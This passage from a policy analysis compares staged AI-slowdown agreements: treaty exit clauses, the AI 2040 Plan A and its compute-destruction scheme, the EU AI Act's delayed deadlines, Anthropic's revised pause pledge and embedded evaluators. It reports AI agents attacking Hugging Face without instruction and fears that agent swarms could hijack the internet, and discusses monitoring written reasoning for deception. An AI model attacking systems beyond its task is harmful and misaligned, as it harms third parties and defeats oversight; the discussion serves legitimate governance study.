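| Rival starts building | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| Members give notice | Month 0 | Month 2 |
| Rival's data centre opens | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Members may exceed the limit | Month 4 | Month 6 |

To be free of the limit by the time the site opens, the members need a notice period no longer than the construction time minus the detection lag. If they discover the site after two months, that leaves only two months for notice. If they discover it when it opens, any notice period is too long.

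Members that are late may still keep their lead, because they are already allowed to train models up to the limit and the rival must reach it before it can pass them. Finke's limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. If the rival's site needed three months to do that much training, it would pass the limit in month 7, a month after the members' release in the second column. With a lower limit, this margin would disappear. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4's every month. If the limit were set at the size of GPT-4's run, a similar site would exceed it in little more than a day.

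Discovery on day one is plausible when a company builds on open ground. Epoch AI dates the start of construction from permits or satellite pictures of land clearing, and low-resolution pictures are available about every three days, weather permitting. But in September 2026 its tracker covered only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The fastest construction may also be the hardest to spot. Finke doesn't name his four-month example, but it is probably xAI's first Colossus data centre in Memphis. A slide deck by the investment firm BOND, citing xAI, gives a construction time of 122 days and notes that the company used a former Electrolux factory, so a search for cleared land would have missed the project.

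Most projects take longer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power capacity. *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*, from the property news site Bisnow, cites an estimate that xAI's second Memphis site took six months to reach 200 megawatts, while comparable projects by other companies took about 15 months. If the rival needed a year and the members noticed after two months, they could manage with a ten-month notice period.

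The scenario also requires a capable rival outside the agreement. Japan is one candidate, since it isn't in NATO. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, so a one-gigawatt site would need less than 1%. A rival would still need the chips. If the members tracked chip sales and learned of a purchase three months before construction began, seven months' notice would be enough even for a four-month project. Finke acknowledges that his figure assumes the members can't reliably predict or prevent such a build-up.

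### What notice does for the other members

A short notice period lets members respond to an outsider but gives them less protection from each other. Suppose the United States gave notice in order to outpace China. Four months later it could train models of any size, using all its chips. China could give notice the same day and leave at the same time, but if it needed another year to build comparable data centres, the warning would be of limited use. The clause allows withdrawal only in response to extraordinary events, but Finke rates their verifiability as low, and governments have disagreed about whether earlier withdrawals were legitimate.

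*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) studied 86 international agreements, 24 of them on the environment. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020), that study found longer notice periods where members had a stronger incentive to defect. Few agreements would give members a stronger incentive to defect than a limit on frontier AI. Yet Finke calculates that his four months would be at only the 28th percentile of the notice periods in Koremenos and Nau's sample.

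An exit clause can also persuade governments to join, because they know they can leave if circumstances change or other members drop out. A long notice period helps protect them if another member decides to leave suddenly. Peacock and colleagues tested this with 619 environmental agreements, mainly using data from 2004 to 2014. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods, although few such agreements existed. They were also more likely to sign if they had accepted similar withdrawal clauses before.

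This evidence applies only partly to AI. A government bound by a pollution treaty for another year pays some extra costs, but a rival doesn't usually gain a military advantage over it in that time. Still, the results suggest that negotiators shouldn't assume governments always prefer the quickest exit, since each government also considers how quickly the others could leave.

MIRI's 12 months' notice instead gives inspectors time to make sure the departing state gives up its chips. A member that used MIRI's clause in response to Finke's rival would remain bound until eight months after the rival's data centre opened, and by then it would have little left to compete with. MIRI's draft relies on denying such outsiders chips or, if necessary, on force.

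The members could agree on a short notice period for withdrawals where inspectors had confirmed that an outsider was building a large data centre, and a longer one for all other withdrawals. The inspectors would need a deadline for their decision, or a member that opposed the withdrawal could delay it while the outsider kept building.

### Doing without an exit clause

If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal provisions in 70% of a sample of international agreements. Only about 6% had no withdrawal provision, no clause allowing temporary exceptions, and no end date. Finke's agreement would still have an end date, so it would bind members for five years rather than indefinitely.

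He bases this advice partly on the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which five powers limited their fleets. The United States and the British Empire could each replace their battleships and other large warships up to a total of 525,000 tons, Japan up to 315,000, and France and Italy up to 175,000 each. The treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924) also required the three largest navies to disarm their surplus warships within six months. The navies then had another year to finish scrapping the ships, usually by sinking them or breaking them up.

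The treaty was to run until 31 December 1936, and any power could end it on that date by giving notice two years earlier. According to the US State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934), Japan's notice arrived on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline, so the treaty ended on the earliest possible date. The notice also released the other four powers, so none of them remained bound while Japan built new ships. Finke mistakenly writes that Japan gave notice at the end of a 24-year period. The treaty had no such period, and Japan gave notice less than 13 years after the signing.

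This history supports a fixed term without early withdrawal better than it supports an agreement without any exit. Even during the fixed term, a power at war could suspend most of its obligations. In its statement, the United States opposed a demand for equal armaments and defended limits proportional to each country's defensive needs. Under Finke's agreement, the leading country might be the one to object. Every member would have the same cap, so the United States could expect its lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months, to shrink. It might then refuse to extend the agreement.

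Finke also cites controversial withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He gives the NPT's notice period as six months, but it is three. North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT is weak evidence against exit clauses, because the country could have expelled the inspectors even if the treaty had no such clause.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It had no end date, but a party could leave because of extraordinary events, as in MIRI's draft. The United States announced its withdrawal in December 2001 and left in 2002. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from defending itself against future missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states. Finke wants an exit clause for this kind of danger, which comes from outside the agreement. But Bush was describing a future threat,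 and an AI power that was tired of the limit could similarly point to any large data centre being built abroad.

Without an exit clause, members that wanted to leave would have to rely on general treaty law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally rules out withdrawal from a treaty that doesn't provide for it. It makes an exception for a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the rise of an outside AI power would probably qualify. However, the exception covers only changes the parties didn't foresee, and governments that had left out the clause because no outside rival existed would have considered the possibility of one. They would do better to include a clause that takes effect only if such a rival appears.

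## Plan A: an AI slowdown designed with its breakdown in mind

MIRI's draft would strongly deter members from leaving an AI agreement, and Finke's would release them after five years. Plan A assumes that an agreement may well collapse whatever its exit terms, so it tries to settle in advance what would happen to the chips. Collapse is a particular concern for Plan A because it would let the United States and China keep building data centres throughout the slowdown, which would leave both with far more compute for a race if the deal failed.

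Plan A comes from *AI 2040*, a fictional history of the years up to 2040 that the AI Futures Project published in the week after 4 July 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the group. His co-authors, according to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on an online forum, are Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt. *AI 2040* recommends its scenario, in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance that Plan A will happen at 3 to 15%, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

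### The order of the steps

The first two steps in the table follow *Executive summary*, a summary by the blogger hardlyworking1. The others come mainly from *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post whose author helped write the scenario. The estimates in the last column are rough.

| Step | What the two countries do | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | List their AI chips and data centres | Nobody can recall the list |
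| First pause | Stop new training runs but keep using existing models | Days |
| Relocation | Move old and new chips into licensed data centres that both sides monitor | Weeks or months, if the host and the rival allow it |
| Controlled progress, from the early 2030s | Train stronger models under a ceiling that rises at the same rate for both, and publish the methods | They can lower the ceiling at once but can't withdraw the methods |
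| Second pause, mid-2030s | Stop at about the level of the best human experts and use these systems for safety research | Days |
| Handover, about 2040 | Give AI systems that researchers judge safe the final say over such things as nuclear weapons | Perhaps impossible |

During the relocation, auditors in the chip factories would check that new chips went only to licensed sites. Investigators would trace older chips through sales records, and Plan A predicts that they would find 98.5% of them.

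### Why build more compute during a slowdown

Plan A calls for AI systems to do much of the safety research, so it also calls for those systems to keep improving. Developers can improve them with better algorithms or more chips. Algorithms leak, and a secret project can use a leaked algorithm immediately, whereas inspectors can watch and guard a building full of chips.

More chips would also let developers choose safer methods that use more computing power. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before answering, which lets people check it for signs of deception. Models that reasoned only in streams of internal numbers might be more efficient, but nobody could read their reasoning. The two countries could agree to ban such models and use the extra chips to make up for any lost efficiency, which Plan A calls a *safety tax*.

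Astral Codex Ten gives three reasons not to go slower. The deal may fall apart before anyone has used the time well. A secret project with the missing 1.5% of chips might succeed after somewhat more than a decade. And as chips and algorithms improve, a university's computers may eventually be enough to train a dangerous system.

But the extra chips have a serious drawback. They would speed up any race that followed a breakdown, and Plan A itself calls them "dry tinder". *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique from the research organisation Forethought, calculates the effect from Plan A's own figures. The world's compute grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase makes an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, about five times as fast.

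| Year | World compute compared with 2030 | Length of an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 14 hours |

Even these figures may be too long. Companies would publish new algorithms before a joint regulator decided which were safe to use, so anyone who broke the agreement could start with the improvements the regulator had forbidden.

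Breakout time would therefore shrink from a year to less than a day, and monthly inspections would be useless by 2033. Inspectors would also have to account for a larger share of the chips as the stock grew. In the scenario, the world has the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. To be sure that nobody had hidden more than 500,000 of them, inspectors would have to account for 99.75%. If the stock grew 100-fold, they would have to account for 99.9975%.

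Parties would be most tempted to cheat just before the handover, when a breakout would be quickest and no later stage of the deal would be left to withhold.

### Data centres within the rival's reach

Plan A's remedy is *mutually assured compute destruction*. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its own in Canada. If the deal collapsed, neither country could defend its sites from the other, but each could wreck its own before leaving. Both would then fall back on smaller stocks of chips agreed on beforehand, in a ratio close to the one before the deal.

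One of the authors says the sites should be so close to the rival because, if they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one might manage to keep its own, or neither might destroy the other's because it would cost too much. An owner that is certain to lose a site has a good reason to destroy it itself, so no bombing is needed.

In Forethought's description, the rival carries out the destruction. American chips would also stop working unless China kept sending them encrypted permission to continue, and Chinese chips would need the same permission from the United States. This arrangement resembles the renewable licences that Scher and colleagues suggested for MIRI's agreement.

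The idea has a predecessor in *mutual assured AI malfunction*, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) described as a form of deterrence in which rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls compute destruction a version of it. Under Plan A, however, the parties would deliberately make their data centres easy to attack.

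### Whether either side would destroy anything

The owner's promise is believable if Chinese troops are crossing into Mongolia, because the Americans would lose the chips anyway. It is much less believable if the deal ends quietly, such as when a new president lets it lapse. The owner would then prefer to keep the data centres running or bring the chips home, and would destroy them only if China threatened to seize them.

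Forethought doubts that China would make that threat. Under nuclear deterrence, each side holds back because the other would retaliate. The same reasoning would discourage China from attacking American data centres, since it would lose its own in Canada, but Plan A needs China to attack anyway.

The fallback stores make this worse. In Forethought's account of the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20% and other countries have 45%. Their shares of the stores are 80%, 8% and 12% respectively. The United States would thus have 1.75 times as much compute as China while the deal lasted, and ten times as much after both had destroyed their data centres. Carrying out the threat would therefore weaken China's position relative to the United States. Washington could use this in any later negotiation, and a government that cared only about its lead might even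 welcome a breakdown.

Both countries would still suffer enormous losses. If the stores held only what each country owned before the deal, they would amount to about a ten-thousandth of the compute in 2040. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which introduces an interview with Kokotajlo, the scenario's economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work. Most people live on a dividend that rises with the amount of compute, so a president who ordered the destruction would cut the income of nearly every voter.

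Forethought adds that the parties would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, because the robots could otherwise soon build new factories, which could make new chips. Such an agreement would require governments to destroy most of their physical economies. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far stronger pressure against destroying them.

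One author suggests adding safer AI models to the stores, along with large numbers of chips that can run only those models. A country that could use these to keep its hospitals and factories running after a breakdown would find it easier to give up the rest. Forethought proposes instead that reliable AI systems bomb the data centres automatically when they detect a violation. That would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could ruin both economies within hours, and few governments would sign such an agreement.

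Other countries' data centres are a further problem. If the United States and China destroyed all their sites in 2040 but left the other 45% standing, the 14 hours in the table would lengthen to only about a day. To make an intelligence explosion last a month, the world would have to destroy more than 99.6% of its compute. In Forethought's example, some European data centres would have to stand within China's reach, so the United States would depend on China to destroy them.

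### What the hosts would be accepting

Astral Codex Ten expects other countries to join in return for access to the AI systems, a share of the wealth they create, and data centres on their soil. The data centres would be a huge investment for Mongolia, a country of about 3.5 million people. But Mongolia would have to let a foreign company prepare the buildings for demolition, and it could lose the whole industry in a day because of a quarrel between two other governments. Forethought thinks the United States might have to keep its forces out of the host country, so Mongolia couldn't expect American protection in return.

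Canada is a military ally of the United States, and it would be hosting Chinese chips that the United States was entitled to threaten. China would have to trust Canada not to help the Americans seize them intact. Mongolia would host the American chips, and its other neighbour, Russia, could also try to take them during a crisis. Neither host could do much to stop the chips from being destroyed, so both would probably demand payment in advance.

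### Chips can go back, but published methods can't

Under *total research transparency*, AI companies would publish their training code and algorithms while keeping model weights and some data secret. Regulators in each country could see what other countries allowed, and independent researchers could look for dangers. Companies would have less reason to race, since competitors could copy any improvement. New companies could enter the market more easily, which would spread power.

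The drawback is that secret projects could read the same publications. One author estimated how much AI progress such projects could use under three arrangements. Under *filtered transparency*, auditors and researchers would work in long-term isolation and pass on only safety information that both sides had approved. Under *algorithmic security*, they would pass on almost nothing.

| Arrangement | Methods and data that leak | Weights that leak | Total progress a secret project could use | Safety information that reaches the public |
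|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 67% | 10% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 1% | 24% | 40% |
| Algorithmic security | 14% | 0.1% | 7% | 0% |

The author assumed that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from the computing power that goes into the weights. The 38% is therefore half of 67% plus half of 10%. The published table labels the 67% as the share that companies would successfully defend, but the totals add up only if it is the share that would leak. All the inputs are personal estimates, so the ranking of the three arrangements is more reliable than the exact percentages.

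Publication would also prevent a return to the earlier balance. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the seven-month American lead that Finke estimates is equivalent to having about 1.9 times as many chips. Before the deal, a tenfold American advantage in chips would therefore have been equivalent to an advantage of about 19-fold. Afterwards, the stores would restore the tenfold advantage in chips, but China would have the same algorithms. Forethought thinks China would probably also have caught up in chip technology.

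The world also would not return to where it started. If methods published during the deal cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten, a stock of chips as large as a country's in 2030 could do ten times as much training. Even if the destruction were carried out perfectly, the race that followed would then be faster than the one the deal had stopped.

The parties could reduce this danger by starting with filtered transparency and publishing everything only after the deal had survived for some years. They couldn't do it in the opposite order. The delay would weaken outside scrutiny in the early years, when regulators would have the least experience.

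Forethought suggests a larger change of order, in which the parties first ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through software. If the resulting systems proved too hard to make safe, the parties could build more chips. Starting with the chips is harder to correct, because nobody would want to tear down thousands of profitable data centres. This is a good argument about hardware, but new software methods are even harder to take back than chips. To keep these methods from helping secret projects, Forethought proposes better security and algorithms that work only on very large clusters. It leans towards software first but isn't sure which order is safer.

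### How likely the authors think failure is

One author, who wrote the supplement on the deal's decline, estimates about a 50% chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously degrade within ten years, or about 6.7% a year if the risk were the same every year. Astral Codex Ten mentions two precedents. The START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons lasted decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the Iran deal held for only about two years.

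A second author puts the risk from secret projects at about 20%. He starts from a colleague's median estimate that a competent Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, and he thinks an American project could divert a similar share. His 20% includes cases in which a project is only on course to overtake the deal and forces the others to react, which may be why it is higher than the scenario's own estimate of a less than 10% chance that a secret project wins. He thinks a breakdown of the deal would be slightly less harmful than a successful secret project but is likely enough to be the bigger risk overall.

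These are judgements, and there is no record of similar agreements to test them against. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, which the AI Futures Project published a day after the scenario, admits to "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy.

### The case for stopping completely

Supporters of a complete halt think that slowing AI drastically would bring most of the benefit by itself. They also fear that the research Plan A permits could lead to a new kind of AI that needs little compute, which would make the monitored data centres irrelevant. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's post, a defender of the plan replied that such sudden jumps have been rare and that Plan A gives no reason to expect more of them.

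The second author thinks a halt would be worse than Plan A because it could break down just as easily, after producing less safety research. Hidden chips would also matter more under a halt. A secret project with 100,000 chips would be negligible in 2040 under Plan A, but it might be the most powerful on Earth if everyone else had dismantled their chips.

On the other hand, a failed halt would leave much less compute for the race that followed. The same author's figures allow a rough comparison, though with a simple slowdown under strict compute limits instead of a complete halt. He gives a 95% chance of a great future if Plan A runs for ten years as written, 50% for the simple slowdown and 20% for no slowdown. If either agreement collapses half the time, and the chance falls back to 20% when the simple slowdown collapses, then the simple slowdown has a 35% chance of a great future overall.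 Plan A has a 47.5% chance at the same collapse rate, even if every collapse ends in disaster.

By these figures, Forethought's warning that a breakdown would be more dangerous isn't enough to reverse the ranking. Forethought also warns that so much compute would make the deal itself less stable, and this could reverse the ranking if it raised the chance of collapse under Plan A above 63%. The result also depends heavily on the 95% chance that Plan A succeeds if it runs as written. If that chance were 70%, the two approaches would be equal.

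### Doubts that there would be a deal at all

Other critics think the disagreement over chips and algorithms is premature. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario has an alarmed president rapidly reorganising an entire industry. But private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear the companies' claims, and a formal treaty would need the Senate's consent. He also thinks the scenario neglects Chinese politics, including the possibility that AI would strengthen the party-state's hold on power.

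A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog questioned whether a low chance of success would deter China from running a secret project. China would gain from slowing the United States even if the project failed, so it might sign the deal and cheat anyway. This is a fair objection to any agreement that restrains the leader more than its rival. It is weaker if the United States would discover the project and end the deal, because China would then lose most of its compute and its access to American methods.

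*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* calls Plan A only half a deal, because the plan describes in detail how governments would monitor and destroy compute but has no real procedures for making decisions. The two governments would have to decide repeatedly how fast to raise the ceiling and which published algorithms companies could use. If both had to agree, either could block progress, as in MIRI's Executive Council. If one could outvote the other, the loser would have to either accept a decision about its own security, or end the deal and risk most of its economy. The negotiators would need to settle these rules before either country moved its chips to the other's border.

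## The EU AI Act and company pledges: stages that their authors can revise

Plan A and the draft treaties are still proposals, but the European Union has been phasing in binding rules on AI since 2025, and AI companies have made conditional promises. These aren't staged agreements in the full sense, because no party has to take a step in return for a rival's. The lawmakers or company managers who set the stages can also change them.

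### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. The EU began with bans on a few practices, such as scoring people for their social behaviour. Duties then started for developers of *general-purpose models*, such as those behind chatbots, but the European Commission could not fine them until a year later. The heaviest duties concern *high-risk systems*. Some of these stand alone, such as software that ranks job applicants, and others are part of products such as medical devices and vehicles.

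In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duty to teach staff about AI ("AI literacy") | 2 February 2025 | Slightly amended, still applies |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
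| Enforcement powers of the Commission and national authorities | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The new bans cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Under the labelling rule, a company that launched an image generator on 1 August 2026 had four months to add labels, while one that launched a day later needed them immediately, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

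Each stage of the EU AI Act begins on a calendar date, whether or not companies have complied with the previous one. The date doesn't guarantee enforcement, because national authorities can act only once member states have set them up, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out.

### Why the high-risk duties moved

The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it did so to give officials more time to produce the standards, tools and guidelines that would help businesses comply. European companies had been asking for a delay. Digital-rights groups opposed it because people would have to wait longer for protection against harms such as faulty hiring systems.

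The Commission's draft made the start date of the duties depend on when standards were available, according to FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which is probably safer, because a conditional start would give companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. But if the standards aren't ready by December 2027, lawmakers will face the same choice again.

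EU officials signed the Omnibus on 8 July 2026 and published it on 24 July, and it took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That was six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have begun. For months, companies had to either prepare for a deadline that would probably move or risk being unprepared if it didn't.

In *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Spanish law firm Garrigues expects that many organisations will have to revisit their compliance plans. A company that had already prepared its stand-alone systems spent its money up to 16 months early. It may also have to redo some of the work, because the Omnibus changed parts of the rules as well as the dates.

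The delay also makes the new deadline less believable. Suppose that preparing early costs a company €1 million and preparing in a rush costs €1.3 million. If the company sees more than about a 23% chance that the EU will cancel the duties before they start, waiting has the lower expected cost. Companies that wait then have a reason to lobby for cancellation.

### Whether rules in force are harder to undo

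The Omnibus appears to confirm that a stage not yet in force is easier to undo than one that already applies. The EU kept the bans, the duties for general-purpose models and the AI literacy duty, and postponed only rules that had not yet taken effect.

This may be because companies can still save the cost of complying if they lobby against a duty before it applies. Once they have paid, a repeal mainly helps competitors that haven't. Companies that have complied may therefore come to defend the rule, much as firms in Chisik's model come to depend on low tariffs. By this reasoning, the companies that prepared early should have opposed the Omnibus, but it is unclear how many did.

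However, the labelling rule and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems had the same original date, and neither was in force when the EU changed them. The EU delayed the labelling rule by four months for older systems and not at all for new ones, but it delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months. Legal status can't explain that difference, and the most likely explanation is the missing standards. The bans also cost most companies little, so few had reason to oppose them.

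The Omnibus is therefore weak evidence that putting a rule into force protects it, and better evidence that a future stage is vulnerable when it is expensive and its technical preparations are late. A limit on AI training that depended on unfinished recording devices would have both problems.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

A company can revise its own stages much faster. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as its models became more capable. AGORA, an archive of AI rules, summarises the policy in its entry *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*. Models of that time needed a basic set of safeguards. Once a model crossed a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help someone develop a nuclear or biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set.

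Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. If the measures weren't ready, Anthropic would have to wait, whatever its competitors did.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic (2026) called the policy a voluntary framework and said it had learned much over more than two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

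One shortcoming was that the thresholds proved "far more ambiguous" than Anthropic had expected, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*. Such ambiguity is a serious problem for a conditional promise, because nobody can enforce the promise without knowing whether its condition has been met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also adds a roadmap of public safety goals, and it includes regular risk reports and external review.

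Competition is a stronger argument for the change. In RAND's model, a country gains nothing by holding back when its rival is already racing, and the old pledge could have required Anthropic to hold back while its competitors raced. But under the new condition, the promise is weakest when competitors are close behind, which is also when a company is most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic also may not know how large its lead is, because competitors keep their unreleased models secret.

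Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still says the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees no explanation of why Amodei expects Anthropic to recognise that situation and then stop.

As the EU did with its high-risk duties, Anthropic changed its pledge before the burdensome part had begun, since it apparently never had to stop training under the old one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0, while the EU took about eight months to pass the Omnibus.

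### Amodei's three steps

Seven months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued for this because AI was increasingly speeding up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies used it for safety research.

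He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help to assess its models during training.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of coordination raise legal difficulties and would need government support.
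3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic took only the first step on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

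Amodei wrote that the steps need not come in strict order. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also expected voluntary standards to work better once evaluators could verify them. This is the argument for building verification before limits, applied to companies. Giving evaluators access is also an easy first step to reverse, since a company can quickly withdraw it, although the evaluators will keep what they have learned.

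### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-level access to its models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR is the only organisation in the top of Anthropic's three tiers for evaluators, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without permission, though those in the middle tier see less. Those in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

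OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares two of these agreements with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Models and safety documents that OpenAI has approved |
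| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, with the same exceptions | Freely with approved staff. With others, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Publishing | Without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Findings for both OpenAI and the public |

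METR will also examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, though OpenAI acknowledged this would be narrower than the assessment METR had proposed. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares this to contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole but says it falls short of Altman's promise.

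Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, made a similar criticism in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees matters because they can point out what evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

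Time is another constraint. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details or were wrong.

OpenAI's restrictions are at least partly visible. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If an employee reveals a problem that Apollo can't establish independently, Apollo can publish the information only if OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

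OpenAI can also end the arrangement without expelling anyone. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, which OpenAI can decline to renew. Finke's five-year limit has the same weakness.

### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will control and monitor its models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. The companies will also meet to develop common standards.

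The accord extends the principle of outside assessment to companies that hadn't joined Altman in promising to match Anthropic. But its four commitments set no deadline, no minimum access for the auditor and no penalty, and don't require anyone to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to The Daily Beast's *Trump, 80, Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Crusade With Embarrassing Mistake*.

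The accord may even have made Altman's promise easier to weaken, because it gave OpenAI a second promise to point to that was easier to keep. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, which was much stronger.

The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law later. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The legislation would also set speed limits, both to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development and to pace progress more generally. Amodei wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas and to keep companies liable for harm they cause. Mowshowitz supports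 much of this but worries that an unwilling company could comply with the reporting rules only on paper.

### What holds each commitment in place

| Commitment | Who can weaken it | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
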